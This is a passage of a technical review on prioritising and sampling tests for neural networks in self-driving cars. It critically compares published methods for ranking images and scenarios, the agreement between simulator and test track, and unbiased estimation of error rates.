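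In their own test, Liu and colleagues report gains of 1.52% to 5.94% from retraining on the top fifth of their ranking. They describe these figures in one place as improvements in average accuracy and in another as the advantage over other methods, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking itself contributed.

All these experiments measure average accuracy. A car maker may care more about one rare failure, such as missing wheelchair users, and fixing it might hardly change the average. A ranking that finds twenty images showing this failure could be valuable even if it looks no better than random selection in a retraining experiment. None of the five studies tests whether ranking has this kind of benefit.

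### Confident errors at the bottom of the list

A ranking can have a high APFD even if it places some errors so far down the list that nobody will ever look at them. Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong. The ranking puts 90 of these errors among the first few hundred images, at an average position of 100, and scatters the other ten through the list, at an average position of 5,000. The positions add up to 59,000, so the APFD is 0.94. This looks close to the maximum of 0.995, although the ranking did no better than chance on a tenth of the errors.

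In a car, those ten could be the most dangerous. Other software can slow the car as a precaution when the network has low confidence about whether an object is a pedestrian, but if the network classifies a pedestrian as a post with high confidence, its output gives the car no reason to slow down.

The simple scores can do badly when a model makes many errors with high confidence, as can happen with adversarial images. On a set of house-number images, half of them adversarial, Li, Chen and colleagues measured an APFD of 0.503 for DeepGini, no better than a random order. Their method, which also uses distance from the training data, reached 0.658. Neuron coverage, which does unusually well on tampered images, reached 0.694.

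Another method, by Liu and colleagues, uses checkpoint variability to rank tests. On adversarial photographs, it averaged a RAUC of 0.937 over the whole list, compared with 0.895 for DeepGini and 0.834 for a random order. The earlier method that trains a ranking model on the network's training history did slightly better, at 0.946, but it needs labelled examples.

Liu and colleagues also tried two training techniques that make a network's probabilities more realistic. Their method remained competitive on these networks, so its advantage does not come only from correcting overconfidence. But if a network gave the same wrong answer for an image with the same confidence throughout training, comparing its checkpoints would not expose the error, and the image would go to the bottom of the list.

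### The same error many times over

Finding 500 errors is less useful if 400 of them have the same cause. The experiments on digits and clothing largely avoid this problem because each image shows a separate object, whereas many frames in a car's video are nearly identical.

Liu and colleagues measure variety by counting types of error, where a type is a pair of true class and predicted class, such as a cyclist mistaken for a pedestrian. For one of their networks with 100 classes, they examined the top 5% of each method's list, or 500 images. Their method found 374 types and DeepGini found 360, so DeepGini's list was also quite varied, at least on this dataset.

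When the researchers ranked the same images only by variability across checkpoints, they found 260 types, a hundred fewer than with DeepGini. Adding the margin raised this to 301, and choosing the checkpoints by the angles between the last layer's weights raised it to 374.

Counting types of error by pairs of classes is crude for driving. Missing a pedestrian because of low sun and missing one because a van hides her legs would count as one type, although the two errors may need different training data. A hundred frames of the same missed pedestrian would correctly count as one type, but the measure cannot be used to keep the other 99 out of the queue.

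DeepGD, a selection method from 2023, reduces repetition by scoring a whole set of images together. It uses a separate, pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, then measures the set's variety by the determinant of a table of similarities between the images. For two images, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so two neighbouring frames with a similarity of 0.95 score about 0.10, and two unrelated images with a similarity of 0 score 1. A set of any size scores 0 if it contains an exact duplicate.

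A genetic algorithm then searches for sets with high DeepGini scores and high variety. It starts with many candidate sets, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. To evaluate DeepGD, its developers grouped misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault. They reported that, on four standard image datasets, DeepGD found more distinct faults than other methods that need no access to the network's internals, and that its selections were better for retraining.

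DeepGD selects a set of fixed size, so the team loses the flexibility of a ranked list. Searching through sets drawn from ten million images would also take far longer than sorting the images once. A recording depot could get part of the benefit by keeping one frame per second, ranking those frames, and using DeepGD on the top few thousand, but it might miss brief errors.

### Small pictures and changed conditions

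Most of these results come from images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one object. The newer methods also gain most on easy data. On photographs at their original resolution in 100 classes, Li, Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.874, only slightly better than the 0.870 of the best simple score. Hyundai's images are 512 by 336 pixels and show several objects each, which is much closer to what a car has to process, but that study did not test the simple scores.

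None of these experiments ranks a collection as large as the ten million images from one car. Ten people who check 9,600 of those images see only the top 0.1% of the list, whereas the first 500 of 10,000 images are the top 5%. A score that works well over the top 5% might still fill the top 0.1% with useless images, such as thousands of frames from a camera with a dirty lens.

Researchers often use artificially altered images to make testing harder, and the kind of alteration can determine which method performs best. Weiss and Tonella criticise the adversarial images in the original DeepGini experiments for favouring DeepGini. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to produce a wrong answer tends to stop just after one class overtakes another, when their probabilities are almost equal. DeepGini prioritises images with such close probabilities. On digits, it scored above 0.98 with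 these adversarial images and 0.878 with ordinary corruption.

The result of 0.503 on adversarial house numbers seems to contradict this. The likely reason is that some attacks keep altering the image after the predicted class changes, which leaves the network confident in the wrong class. Results on adversarial images therefore depend on the attack and are a poor guide to road conditions without attacks.

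Corrupted images are more relevant because they imitate noise, blur and bad weather. The next table shows how the APFD of two methods changed in experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues.

| Data | DeepGini, clean | DeepGini, corrupted | Ambiguity and atypicality, clean | Ambiguity and atypicality, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.837 | 0.548 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.772 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.725 |
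| House numbers | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| News articles | 0.851 | 0.732 | 0.863 | 0.748 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.956 | 0.818 |

Some of each drop is unavoidable because a network makes more errors on corrupted data, which lowers the best possible APFD. But a random order scores 0.50 regardless of the number of errors, and DeepGini barely beat that on corrupted clothing images. The newer method hardly helped, and the best method reached only 0.589.

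Weiss and Tonella found a much higher value, 0.724, for DeepGini on corrupted images of clothing. Their test set also included clean images, which probably explains part of the difference, because a ranking can score well on a mixed set just by putting the corrupted images first. When every image is corrupted, a ranking scores well only if it puts the images the network got wrong ahead of the other difficult ones.

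A fleet could face either situation. If one car out of thirty drives through snow, a simple score would probably rank its images near the top, and people would quickly learn that the network has trouble with snow. If the whole fleet moves to a snowy city, all the images are unfamiliar, and the score has to separate errors from correct predictions among them. Byun and colleagues saw a similar pattern on new digits that were not artificially corrupted. Their rankings worked less well for the networks whose accuracy had dropped most on those digits.

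A team needs ranking less when errors are common. If the network is wrong on a third of the snowy images, ten people labelling 9,600 randomly chosen ones will find about 3,200 errors in a day, which is more than enough to start retraining. Ranking saves the most labour later, once the network has learned to handle snow and its errors are rare again.

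## Which driving scenarios should be run first?

Driving failures develop over several seconds, so a team has to run whole scenarios to find them. An image score can bring a missed pedestrian to the top of the labelling queue, but it can't predict whether the car would have hit her. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second points two degrees away from the direction of its lane. Between one camera frame and the next it moves about two centimetres sideways, too little to count as an error. After three seconds it has moved two metres and is probably leaving the lane. Each steering command also changes what the camera records next, so small errors can grow or cancel out.

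Scenarios rarely need labels, but they take time to run. Simulating Ali's 32,580 roads takes more than 1,000 hours, and testing on a track occupies a whole crew. Scenarios therefore need to be prioritised too, but the scores have to come from other information, such as the shape of the road or the car's behaviour on an earlier run.

### Ordering roads before anyone has driven them

In *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) ordered roads for the BeamNG simulator using no earlier test results except running times. Each test consists of a road, a starting point and a destination. The car fails if it strays more than two metres from the centre of its lane.

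Each road is described by 16 features, including its length, the number of left and right turns, the total angle of the turns and the average radius. Some features overlap, since a road with many turns usually has a large total angle. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combines the 16 features into ten uncorrelated numbers that keep 98% of the variation. The difference between two roads is then the straight-line distance between their lists of ten numbers.

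A good order should start with roads that are quick to run and unlike each other. Birchler and colleagues measure this with two sums, where i is a road's position in the order:

diversity = sum of (difference from the previous road / i)

cost = sum of (running time / i).

Dividing by the position i gives earlier roads more weight. Suppose road A takes 60 seconds, B takes 90 and C takes 120. A and B differ by 1, B and C by 3, and A and C by 4. The order A, B, C has a weighted time of 60 + 45 + 40 = 145 and a diversity of 1/2 + 3/3 = 1.5. The order A, C, B has a slightly higher weighted time, 150, but twice the diversity, 3. Neither order is better on both sums. The order C, A, B is worse than A, C, B on both, with a weighted time of 180 and a diversity of 2.3, so a team can rule it out.

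The researchers use a genetic algorithm to find good orders, as DeepGD does for sets of images. It starts with 100 random orders and alters some of them, for example by swapping two roads or reversing part of the list. After 4,000 rounds it returns a set of orders. No other order it found beats any of these on both sums. The researchers pick the one closest to an imaginary order with the best value for each sum.

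They compared this two-goal search with random orders and with a much simpler greedy method, which builds the list one road at a time, always adding the road with the most difference from those already chosen per second of running time. The table shows how many failing roads were run in the first 20% of the running time under each order. The random column gives the best of the random orders.

| Driving software | Roads | Failing roads | Time to run all | Random | Greedy | Two-goal search |
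|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG's driver, cautious | 1,178 | 312 | 16 hours | 87 | 203 | 234 |
| BeamNG's driver, aggressive | 5,638 | 2,543 | 28 hours | 154 | 394 | 469 |
| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 1,045 | 106 hours | 225 | 760 | 845 |

In the first and last rows, the two-goal search found 75% and 81% of the failures in a fifth of the time. The counts in the middle row are inconsistent and hard to interpret, because a random order should find about a fifth of the 2,543 failing roads, or roughly 500, rather than 154. The methods still rank in the same order as in the other rows.

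The genetic algorithm took about 12 minutes on average, less than half a percent of the time needed to run the tests, but the greedy method took about a fifth as long and did nearly as well. On a version of APFD that counts running time instead of positions in the list, random orders averaged 0.50, the greedy method 0.795 and the two-goal search about 0.82. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing the road features and running times, whichever method sorts the tests.

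It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from running times alone, because Birchler and colleagues did not include a baseline that runs the shortest roads first. That baseline would also get through many tests in the first fifth of the time. The orders that put the most diverse and slowest roads first performed worst, which suggests that speed matters a great deal.

These results are also little evidence about DNNs. Both driving programs are given the exact shape of the road and plan a path along it, so they don't have to recognise a lane in a camera image. They mostly have to set the right speed for each bend. Road shape is an obvious clue to where that will go wrong, but it gives no information about low sun or worn lane markings.

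### Shortening a recorded drive

The five researchers who surveyed developers about their testing needs later built one of the tools they had recommended. *Scenario-based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents the tool, STRaP, which shortens recordings of earlier drives and puts the remaining pieces in order of priority. They tried it on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that has separate modules for detecting obstacles, reading traffic lights, predicting movement and planning the car's path.

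A recording stores all the messages that the modules exchange. STRaP first aligns these messages in time, because the modules produce them at different rates. For example, Apollo's localisation module produces a message every 0.1 seconds and its prediction module every 0.15 seconds.

STRaP then encodes each moment of the drive as a list of numbers. The list records which kinds of object are present and what they are doing, such as a car changing lanes or a round traffic light showing red. If developers have changed only the traffic light module, STRaP ignores most features unrelated to traffic lights.

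STRaP then cuts the recording wherever the list changes, so ten minutes in one lane of an empty motorway become a single segment. It keeps only about the first three seconds of each segment, and if two segments have the same list, it keeps one of them. During replay, it adds the one second of recording before each segment so that modules that depend on recent history start in the right state.

To order the segments, STRaP gives each feature a weight equal to the total number of frames divided by the number in which the feature appears. For example, if a recording has 1,000 frames, of which 800 contain a car, 200 a traffic light and 50 a pedestrian, the weights are 1.25, 5 and 20. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. A segment with a car and a traffic light then scores 0.24, and one with a car and a pedestrian scores 0.81. Segments with rare or numerous features therefore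 come first, on the assumption that networks make more mistakes in scenes that were rare in their training data.

To test STRaP, the researchers recorded three drives in a simulator and then put small faults into Apollo's code, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. They counted a fault as detected if the changed module's output differed from the recorded output in more than 10% of the frames. Smaller differences could be chance, because Apollo's output varies even when the code is unchanged.

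STRaP shortened the recordings by 34% to 77%, depending on the map and the module, and the shortened versions still exposed 428 of the 433 faults exposed by the full recordings. Its ordering was less impressive, with an average APFD of 0.61, against 0.50 for a random order and 0.46 for the original order of the drive. For obstacle detection, which has to find pedestrians, the APFD was only 0.53.

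STRaP removed up to three-quarters of a recording and still found 98.8% of the faults, but the experiment was fairly easy. The three drives lasted between 73 and 96 seconds each. Apollo supplies its networks as finished binary files, so the researchers could not alter them and changed the surrounding code instead. Most code faults alter a module's output in many different scenes, so almost any selection of scenes will expose them. A retrained network that fails only on wheelchair users at dusk would be a much harder test. STRaP might treat the one segment that matters as a duplicate, because its lists would contain "pedestrian" whether or not the person used a wheelchair.

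STRaP can also miss brief errors. It smooths out changes that last only a moment, since they rarely affect the driving and would otherwise split the recording into tiny pieces. Deng and colleagues think this explains most of the faults it missed, which involved short-lived errors in the position of traffic lights. But brief changes sometimes matter. In the Tempe recording, a tool that smooths out changes of class and keeps only three seconds could remove the part that explains the crash.

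STRaP compares the new software's output with the old software's, so developers don't need labels, but they do have to check the differences it finds, because some are improvements. For example, the old traffic light network may have misread a red light as green where the new one reads it correctly. As with any replay, STRaP can only identify moments when the new software would act differently. Developers then need a simulator to find out whether the difference is dangerous.

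### Grouping road sections by how the car drove them

*Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, 2026) combines the shape of a road with a record of how the car handled it. It uses the same dataset of 32,580 roads, called OpenCat. In the main experiment, DAVE-2 again drives the roads in Udacity's simulator, and a test fails if the car leaves the road.

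The method first cuts each road into straight sections, left bends and right bends. A section counts as a bend if its curvature exceeds 0.015 per metre, which means a radius below about 67 metres. The method then compares bends by their shape and by how the car drove them, giving the two equal weight. It compares shapes using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one curve to match another. The driving comparison uses how much the car's speed, steering and rate of turning varied, and its average distance from the centre line.

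A clustering algorithm groups sections that are similar in both respects. From each group, the method takes up to three sections, with low, medium and high curvature, and selects the roads that contain them. These roads form a short suite, and the others stay in a second queue. Within each queue, the order depends on a score:

score = 0.5 × difficulty of the shape + 0.5 × difficulty of the driving + 0.25 if the road has failed before.

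A road with a shape score of 0.6 and a driving score of 0.8 that has failed before gets a priority score of 0.95. It runs before a road with a shape score of 0.9 and a driving score of 0.7 that has never failed, which gets 0.80.

The short suites were on average 89% smaller than the full ones. Ali and colleagues report in their abstract that the short suites kept 79% of the failing roads, but they give 73% in their conclusion. The 73% is also the average of their listed results for the individual campaigns, the batches of up to about 970 roads that make up OpenCat. The 79% matches the average for roads from only one of the three programs that generated OpenCat.

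Ali and colleagues also report that the first ten tests in their ordering find up to 95 times as many failures as ten random tests. In a campaign of 950 roads, ten random tests find about 1% of the failures on average, so 95 times is the maximum, reached when the first ten roads contain all the failures. The median was 78 times. Some individual values need caution because in one campaign the first ten roads supposedly contained 87% of 13 failures, which would be more than eleven failures in ten roads. The APFD values, between 0.82 and 0.97, are very good and easier to compare with those of other methods.

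But the ranking had a big advantage, because it used DAVE-2's driving on each road and whether DAVE-2 had failed there, and the researchers then measured how early it found the roads on which DAVE-2 fails. They describe no updated version of the network, so it seems that the same runs supplied both the scores and the failures. A car that leaves the road will also have strayed far from the centre line, so a ranking that includes that distance uses something very close to the result it is meant to predict. In real regression testing, the team has changed the network and wants to know which roads the new version fails on. Old failures are a reasonable guide to that if the change is small, but the experiment does not measure how good a guide they are.

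When Ali and colleagues left out the driving data and grouped the roads by shape alone, most of the benefit disappeared. For the largest group of campaigns, the method selected an average of 170 of about 960 roads (18%), and these contained 18% of the failures, no better than a random selection of that size. With the driving data, 185 roads contained 82% of the failures. For the other two groups, selection by shape found only 5% and 3% of the failures with about 2% of the roads.

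This appears to contradict Birchler and colleagues, who got good results using road shape. The difference may lie in the driving systems. DAVE-2 steers using camera images, so it can fail on a gentle bend for reasons unrelated to the bend's shape. Birchler and colleagues also used running times, which Ali and colleagues did not.

### The failures outside the short suite

A car that passes every road in the short suite might still fail on the full collection. Even with the more favourable figure of 79%, the suite leaves out about one in five of the roads known to cause a failure, so passing it doesn't show how the car would handle them.

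In the campaign, DAVE-2 failed on 345 of the 32,580 roads. The short suites contain 3,095 of these roads, including about 243 of the failing ones. DAVE-2 therefore failed on about one road in 13 in the suites, compared with about one in 290 among the 29,485 left out. The selection clearly concentrates the failures, but a developer who repaired every failure in the short suites might still have a car that leaves the road on about 102 of the omitted roads.

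Some of the 102 missing failures may share a cause with failures still in the suites, so that repairing one would repair the other. Grouping similar sections should make this more likely. Ali and colleagues count failing roads, not causes, so their results don't show how many of the missing failures have different causes, and a safety argument has to assume that some do.

The loss is much less serious if the team uses the short suites only to decide what to run first. At two minutes per road, the short suites take 103 hours and the full collection takes 1,086. A team could run the short suites after every change and the full collection before a release, which is how Ali and colleagues intend the second queue to work. The 21% is missing from the evidence only if the team runs out of time and releases the software without finishing the full collection.

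### A different driver or simulator

A ranking based on one network's behaviour would be more useful if it also worked for another network. Ali and colleagues tested this by having a second network, Chauffeur, drive the roads they had selected for DAVE-2. Both networks steer from camera images, but DAVE-2 uses only the current image, while Chauffeur also uses information from earlier ones.

On average, only 34% of the failures on these roads were common to both networks. The overlap was 52% for one group of campaigns, 25% for another and 21% for the third. Chauffeur also failed on fewer of the selected roads than DAVE-2, which is not surprising, since the selection targeted DAVE-2's weaknesses. The researchers did not run Chauffeur on the roads left out of the suite, so the suite could have missed many of Chauffeur's failures.

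For a team that tests several networks, the study recommends relying mainly on road shape, because behaviour transfers poorly between networks. That advice is hard to follow, since road shape alone selected DAVE-2's failures little better than chance in the same study. It may be wiser to run the full collection once for each new kind of network and use the new driving data from then on. An update that only adjusts the weights of the same network probably needs less testing, but the study compares two different designs, so it doesn't show how much less.

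Even among drivers that don't use a neural network, failure rates differ greatly. Birchler and colleagues ran nearly the same roads with BeamNG's aggressive driver, which failed on 45% of them, and with Driver.AI, which failed on 19%.

Changing the simulator as well had an even larger effect on OpenCat. BeamNG's built-in driver had failed on about 12,700 of the roads, while DAVE-2 failed on only 345 in Udacity's simulator. So at least 97% of the roads that had failed on the first platform passed on the second. One likely reason is that the programs that generated the roads searched for ones that would bring a BeamNG car close to the edge, and roads that exploit one driver's weaknesses tend to be easier for another.

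A developer that inherits a list of "critical scenarios" from a different car should therefore treat it as suggestions for what to test. The scenarios may still be worth running, but their old results and order provide little information about the new car.

### From the simulator to a test track

Switching simulators is a smaller change than moving from a simulator to a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of moving to a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a detailed copy of part of the site in a simulator.

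They chose a single scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops halfway and then walks on. Three values could vary: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long she stops (1 to 3 seconds). A computer drew random values and simulated 1,294 versions. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which is only slightly more than the 2.1 metres from the car's centre to its front bumper. About 2% of the versions (roughly 26) were unsafe.

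On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and another half-day for about 25 runs, which is around two and a half person-hours per run. Running all 1,294 versions once would have taken the same crew 52 days, so the researchers selected seven and ran each two to five times.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
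|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that the simulator had predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs it had predicted would be safe, 6.7% were unsafe. A run was therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe if the simulator had predicted that it would be.

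With only eight runs, five of them unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and the runs repeat only two versions of one scenario. Still, the difference between the groups is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Repeated runs of the same version also varied a great deal. For one version, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. One of the two versions that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem. Part of the variation came from the equipment, because the platform could not start automatically and somebody had to start a timer when the car moved off and then launch the dummy by hand.

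To separate such effects from faults in the simulator, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings that had occurred on the track. The simulated paths resembled the real one but were about a metre away from it on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. Fremont and colleagues say that, because of the largest gaps between simulation and track, their simulator can't yet support guarantees about the real car.

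They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. Only one, the collision, came from a failure to detect the pedestrian. In another, the software predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between decisions to wait for her and to go first. A ranking of camera images would have been unlikely to find those four, because the network had detected the pedestrian and the problem came from what the software did next.

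### Choosing which scenarios to stage

Judging by the agreement rates, a team that wants to see failures on the track would do much better to start with the versions that failed in simulation. In a day of 25 runs, it could expect about 16 unsafe ones, compared with about two if it picked versions at random from the 1,294.

The same rates are much less reassuring about the versions that passed. The simulator passed about 1,268 versions and rejected about 26, of which about 16 would be unsafe on the track. If one in 15 of the passes were unsafe, as in the track runs, there would be 85 real failures among them, five times as many as among the rejected versions. That estimate is surely too high, because two-thirds of the runs used versions chosen for being close to failure. But if only 1.3% of the passes were wrong, they would still include as many real failures as the rejected versions, and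 five safe runs of clearly safe versions can't rule that out. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 230 safe runs of randomly chosen passes, or more than nine days with a crew of eight.

Smaller vehicles make such comparisons cheaper. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares virtual and physical testing with the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car that follows a lane using a trained network. The car comes with a simulator that models it closely, so researchers can train and test the same kind of software in both settings without hiring a track. The car can also go off course hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But the paper's results apply most directly to lane keeping, and researchers would need a full-sized car to find out whether a simulator reproduces a lidar's view of a pedestrian or heavy braking on a wet road.

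Developers use simulation to gather evidence of safety as well as to choose track tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo checks its software in scenarios where another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. The software has to do at least as well as a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger. Waymo runs most of these tests virtually because there are too many to stage in the time available. When a simulated pass counts as evidence of safety, a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong failure, because the fault it misses can be released with the software, while a wrong failure wastes a few hours on the track or some engineering time.

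A team with 25 track runs in a day should therefore keep some for versions that passed in simulation. It could use 15 runs to test five failed versions three times each, since a failure that occurs half the time will go unseen in three runs only once in eight. The other ten could go to passing versions drawn at random. Those ten will usually be uneventful, but over many track days they are the only runs that show how often the simulator passes a car that fails on the track. They are also the only runs chosen at random, which matters for estimating a failure rate from track results.

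## Can tests chosen to find failures also measure how often failures occur?

Testing a network on images chosen because it seems likely to get them wrong makes its error rate look far too high, which statisticians call selection bias. Suppose a car has recorded 10,000 images, and its network is wrong on 200 of them, or 2%. If a team labels the 500 images ranked most likely to be errors and finds that the network is wrong on 120, the measured error rate is 24%, twelve times the true rate.

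Labelling further down the list improves the estimate only slowly. If the next 500 images contain 30 errors, the total is 150 errors in 1,000 images, and 15% is still far too high. The team also can't correct its estimate by dividing by twelve, because the right divisor depends on how many errors are in the images it hasn't labelled.

### Sampling from both ends of the list

The team can fix this by changing how it picks the 500 images. It puts the 1,000 highest-scoring images in one group and the other 9,000 in another, then labels 250 drawn at random from each. The high-scoring group has 150 errors, so about 15% of its sample will be wrong. The low-scoring group has 50 errors, or 0.56%. The team then weights each result by the group's share of all the images:

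error rate = 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.56% = 2%.

The estimate from any single sample will differ a little from this, but it is right on average. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 500 images drawn at random from the whole collection. For the same amount of labelling, the team also finds about 39 errors instead of 10 to use for repairs.

An unequal split would narrow the estimate's margin, but only barely. The usual rule gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which here means 174 labels for the high-scoring group and 326 for the other. With this split, the team would find only 28 errors.

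Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. A sample of 250 images from it contains one or two errors on average, but about one sample in four contains none. When that happens, the estimate drops to about 1.5%, and the standard formula for the margin treats the whole group as error-free. Yet finding no errors in 250 images is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2% in that group, which could add 1.1 points to the total. A car maker has good reason to be cautious about this group because it includes the errors that the network makes with high confidence.

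Even with a bad ranking, the estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise. If the scores were useless and both groups had an error rate of 2%, the margin of error would widen to about 1.5 points, and the team would have done better with a plain random sample.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same correction works without groups, as long as the team knows how likely each image was to be selected. In the example, an image in the high-scoring group had a 1 in 4 chance and one in the low-scoring group a 1 in 36 chance. Each error found therefore stands for 4 errors in the high-scoring group or 36 in the other. If the team finds 38 errors in one sample and 1 in the other, it estimates 38 × 4 + 36 = 188 errors in total, or 1.88%. In general,

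error rate = (1/N) × sum of (z / π),

where N is the number of images in the collection, z is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and π is the image's chance of selection. The sum covers only the labelled images. This is called inverse-probability weighting. It is right on average because an error with a 1 in 36 chance enters one sample in 36 and then counts as 36 errors, so over many samples it counts as one.

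The method works only if every image has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for images that are never sampled. If the team sampled only from the top 1,000 images and assumed the rest were correct, it would miss the 50 errors outside that group, and its estimated error rate would average 1.5% however many images it labelled.

Recording rules can also exclude failures before anyone ranks the images. A car that saves recordings only after hard braking may keep no record of a pedestrian it failed to brake for. Saving a few random minutes from every drive would give such cases a known chance of selection.

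### A small sample that resembles the whole

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) tried to make small samples for operational testing as representative as possible. A random sample of 100 road images can easily contain too many night scenes or too few junctions, which makes the estimate less precise. Their method, cross entropy-based sampling (CES), checks for such imbalances using the neurons in the network's last hidden layer.

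CES divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections and counts what share of all the unlabelled images falls into each. It then looks for a sample with similar shares. For one neuron, the mismatch is

cross-entropy = −sum of (share of all images × ln(share of the sample)).

Suppose a neuron has two sections, with 70% of all images in one and 30% in the other. A sample with the same shares has a cross-entropy of 0.61, the lowest possible value. A sample split 50–50 has 0.69, and one split 90–10 has 0.76. CES averages the cross-entropy over all the neurons. It starts with 30 random images, then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that gives the lowest average. It repeats these draws until the sample is large enough. People then label the sample, and its error rate is the estimate.

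Li, Cao and colleagues ran 20 experiments with networks for digits, photographs and steering. To reach the same precision as random sampling, CES needed between 38% and 71% as many labels, and about half as many on average. With two steering networks, it needed 59% as many on ordinary road images and between 38% and 53% when the researchers changed the lighting or covered parts of the picture.

The saving was smallest, at 29%, for a digit network that was right on 98.7% of images. Representative sampling helps less when errors are rare, as the example with 10,000 images also shows. A representative sample of 500 would take 50 images from the high-scoring group and 450 from the other, and would narrow the margin only from 1.20 points to 1.14. Most of the gain in that example came from taking more than a proportional share of high-scoring images and correcting for it with weights.

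The researchers also tried grouping images by the network's confidence. They chose 80% of the images to label from the fifth with the lowest confidence, and weighted the results by group size. For three properly trained digit networks, this needed 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling. They then trained networks on data with swapped labels, for example with every 8 marked as 0 and every 0 as 8. These networks were often wrong even when their confidence was high. Grouping by confidence then needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling, because the high-confidence group contained many of the errors but received only a fifth of the labels. CES still needed only about half as many labels as random sampling.

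Grouping by confidence saves the most labelling when the network suits its surroundings, but a team moving a fleet to a new city is testing because it doesn't yet know whether the network suits that city.

### Looking for errors and measuring them at once

An accurate network makes few errors on a representative sample, so testers have few to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) therefore proposes DeepEST, which searches for errors and adjusts its estimate of how often they occur to account for the search. It labels one image at a time. With a probability of 80%, it picks the next image using weights based on a score such as low confidence or surprise adequacy, and otherwise picks at random. The random picks give every remaining image some chance of selection.

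After each test, DeepEST estimates the total number of errors. It starts with the number already found and, if the new test reveals an error, adds 1 divided by that test's chance of being selected. Suppose it has found 40 errors among 10,000 images, and the next image had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected. The estimate for this step is 2,040 errors, or 20.4%, if the network gets that image wrong, and 40 errors, or 0.4%, if it gets it right. The final estimate is the average over all the steps.

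High-confidence errors can distort this average. After 100 labels, an image that only a random pick could reach has about a 1 in 49,500 chance of being picked next. If DeepEST picks it and it is an error, it counts as 49,500 errors, five times the number of images in the collection. Even averaged over 200 steps, this raises the estimated error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The estimates are right on average only because such jumps are very rare.

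Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and image collection, using 200 labels for each. For one digit network, random sampling found 3 of the 132 errors on average, CES found 2, and DeepEST guided by confidence found 65. In the abstract, they claim that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing methods, but the detailed results are more mixed. The version guided by confidence found 2 to 32 times as many errors as CES, and some other versions found hardly more than CES.

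The version guided by confidence also gave less precise estimates than random sampling in all five cases. A version that combined confidence with surprise found fewer errors, though still about two to nine times as many as random sampling. Its estimates were more precise than random sampling's in three of the five cases (both digit networks and one of the photograph networks).

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks. One of its new methods, stratified sampling, divides the images into ten groups by score and labels more images from large or varied groups. Another draws images with probability proportional to their score, then weights each image by the inverse of that probability. The table shows the average number of errors among 200 labelled images for five of the eight methods, with confidence as the score where a method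 needs one.

| Sampling method | Digits | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| CES | 16 | 56 | 70 |
| Stratified | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| Proportional to score | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |

Guerriero and colleagues conclude that all the methods estimate accuracy about equally well except DeepEST and a two-stage method, which did worse. The two-stage method occasionally produced very inaccurate estimates when its sample included errors that the network had made with high confidence. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons and plain random sampling in half of them, but the differences in precision were mostly small. Sampling in proportion to the score gave the best compromise between precision and the number of errors found.

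CES did less well than in its creators' tests. On the photographs with 100 classes, its estimates sometimes got worse with more labels. That should not happen if the sample resembles the full set, and if it doesn't, CES has no selection probabilities to correct the estimate. The paper reports that CES was never among the three most precise methods, although one of the paper's tables ranks it first for steering.

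For the two steering networks, the researchers counted an output as an error if it was wrong by at least 12.5 degrees. Sampling in proportion to surprise found about 32 such errors among 200 images, compared with 18 and 10 for random sampling. This is the result closest to driving, and it suggests that a team can search for bad steering commands and still get a sound estimate of how often they occur.

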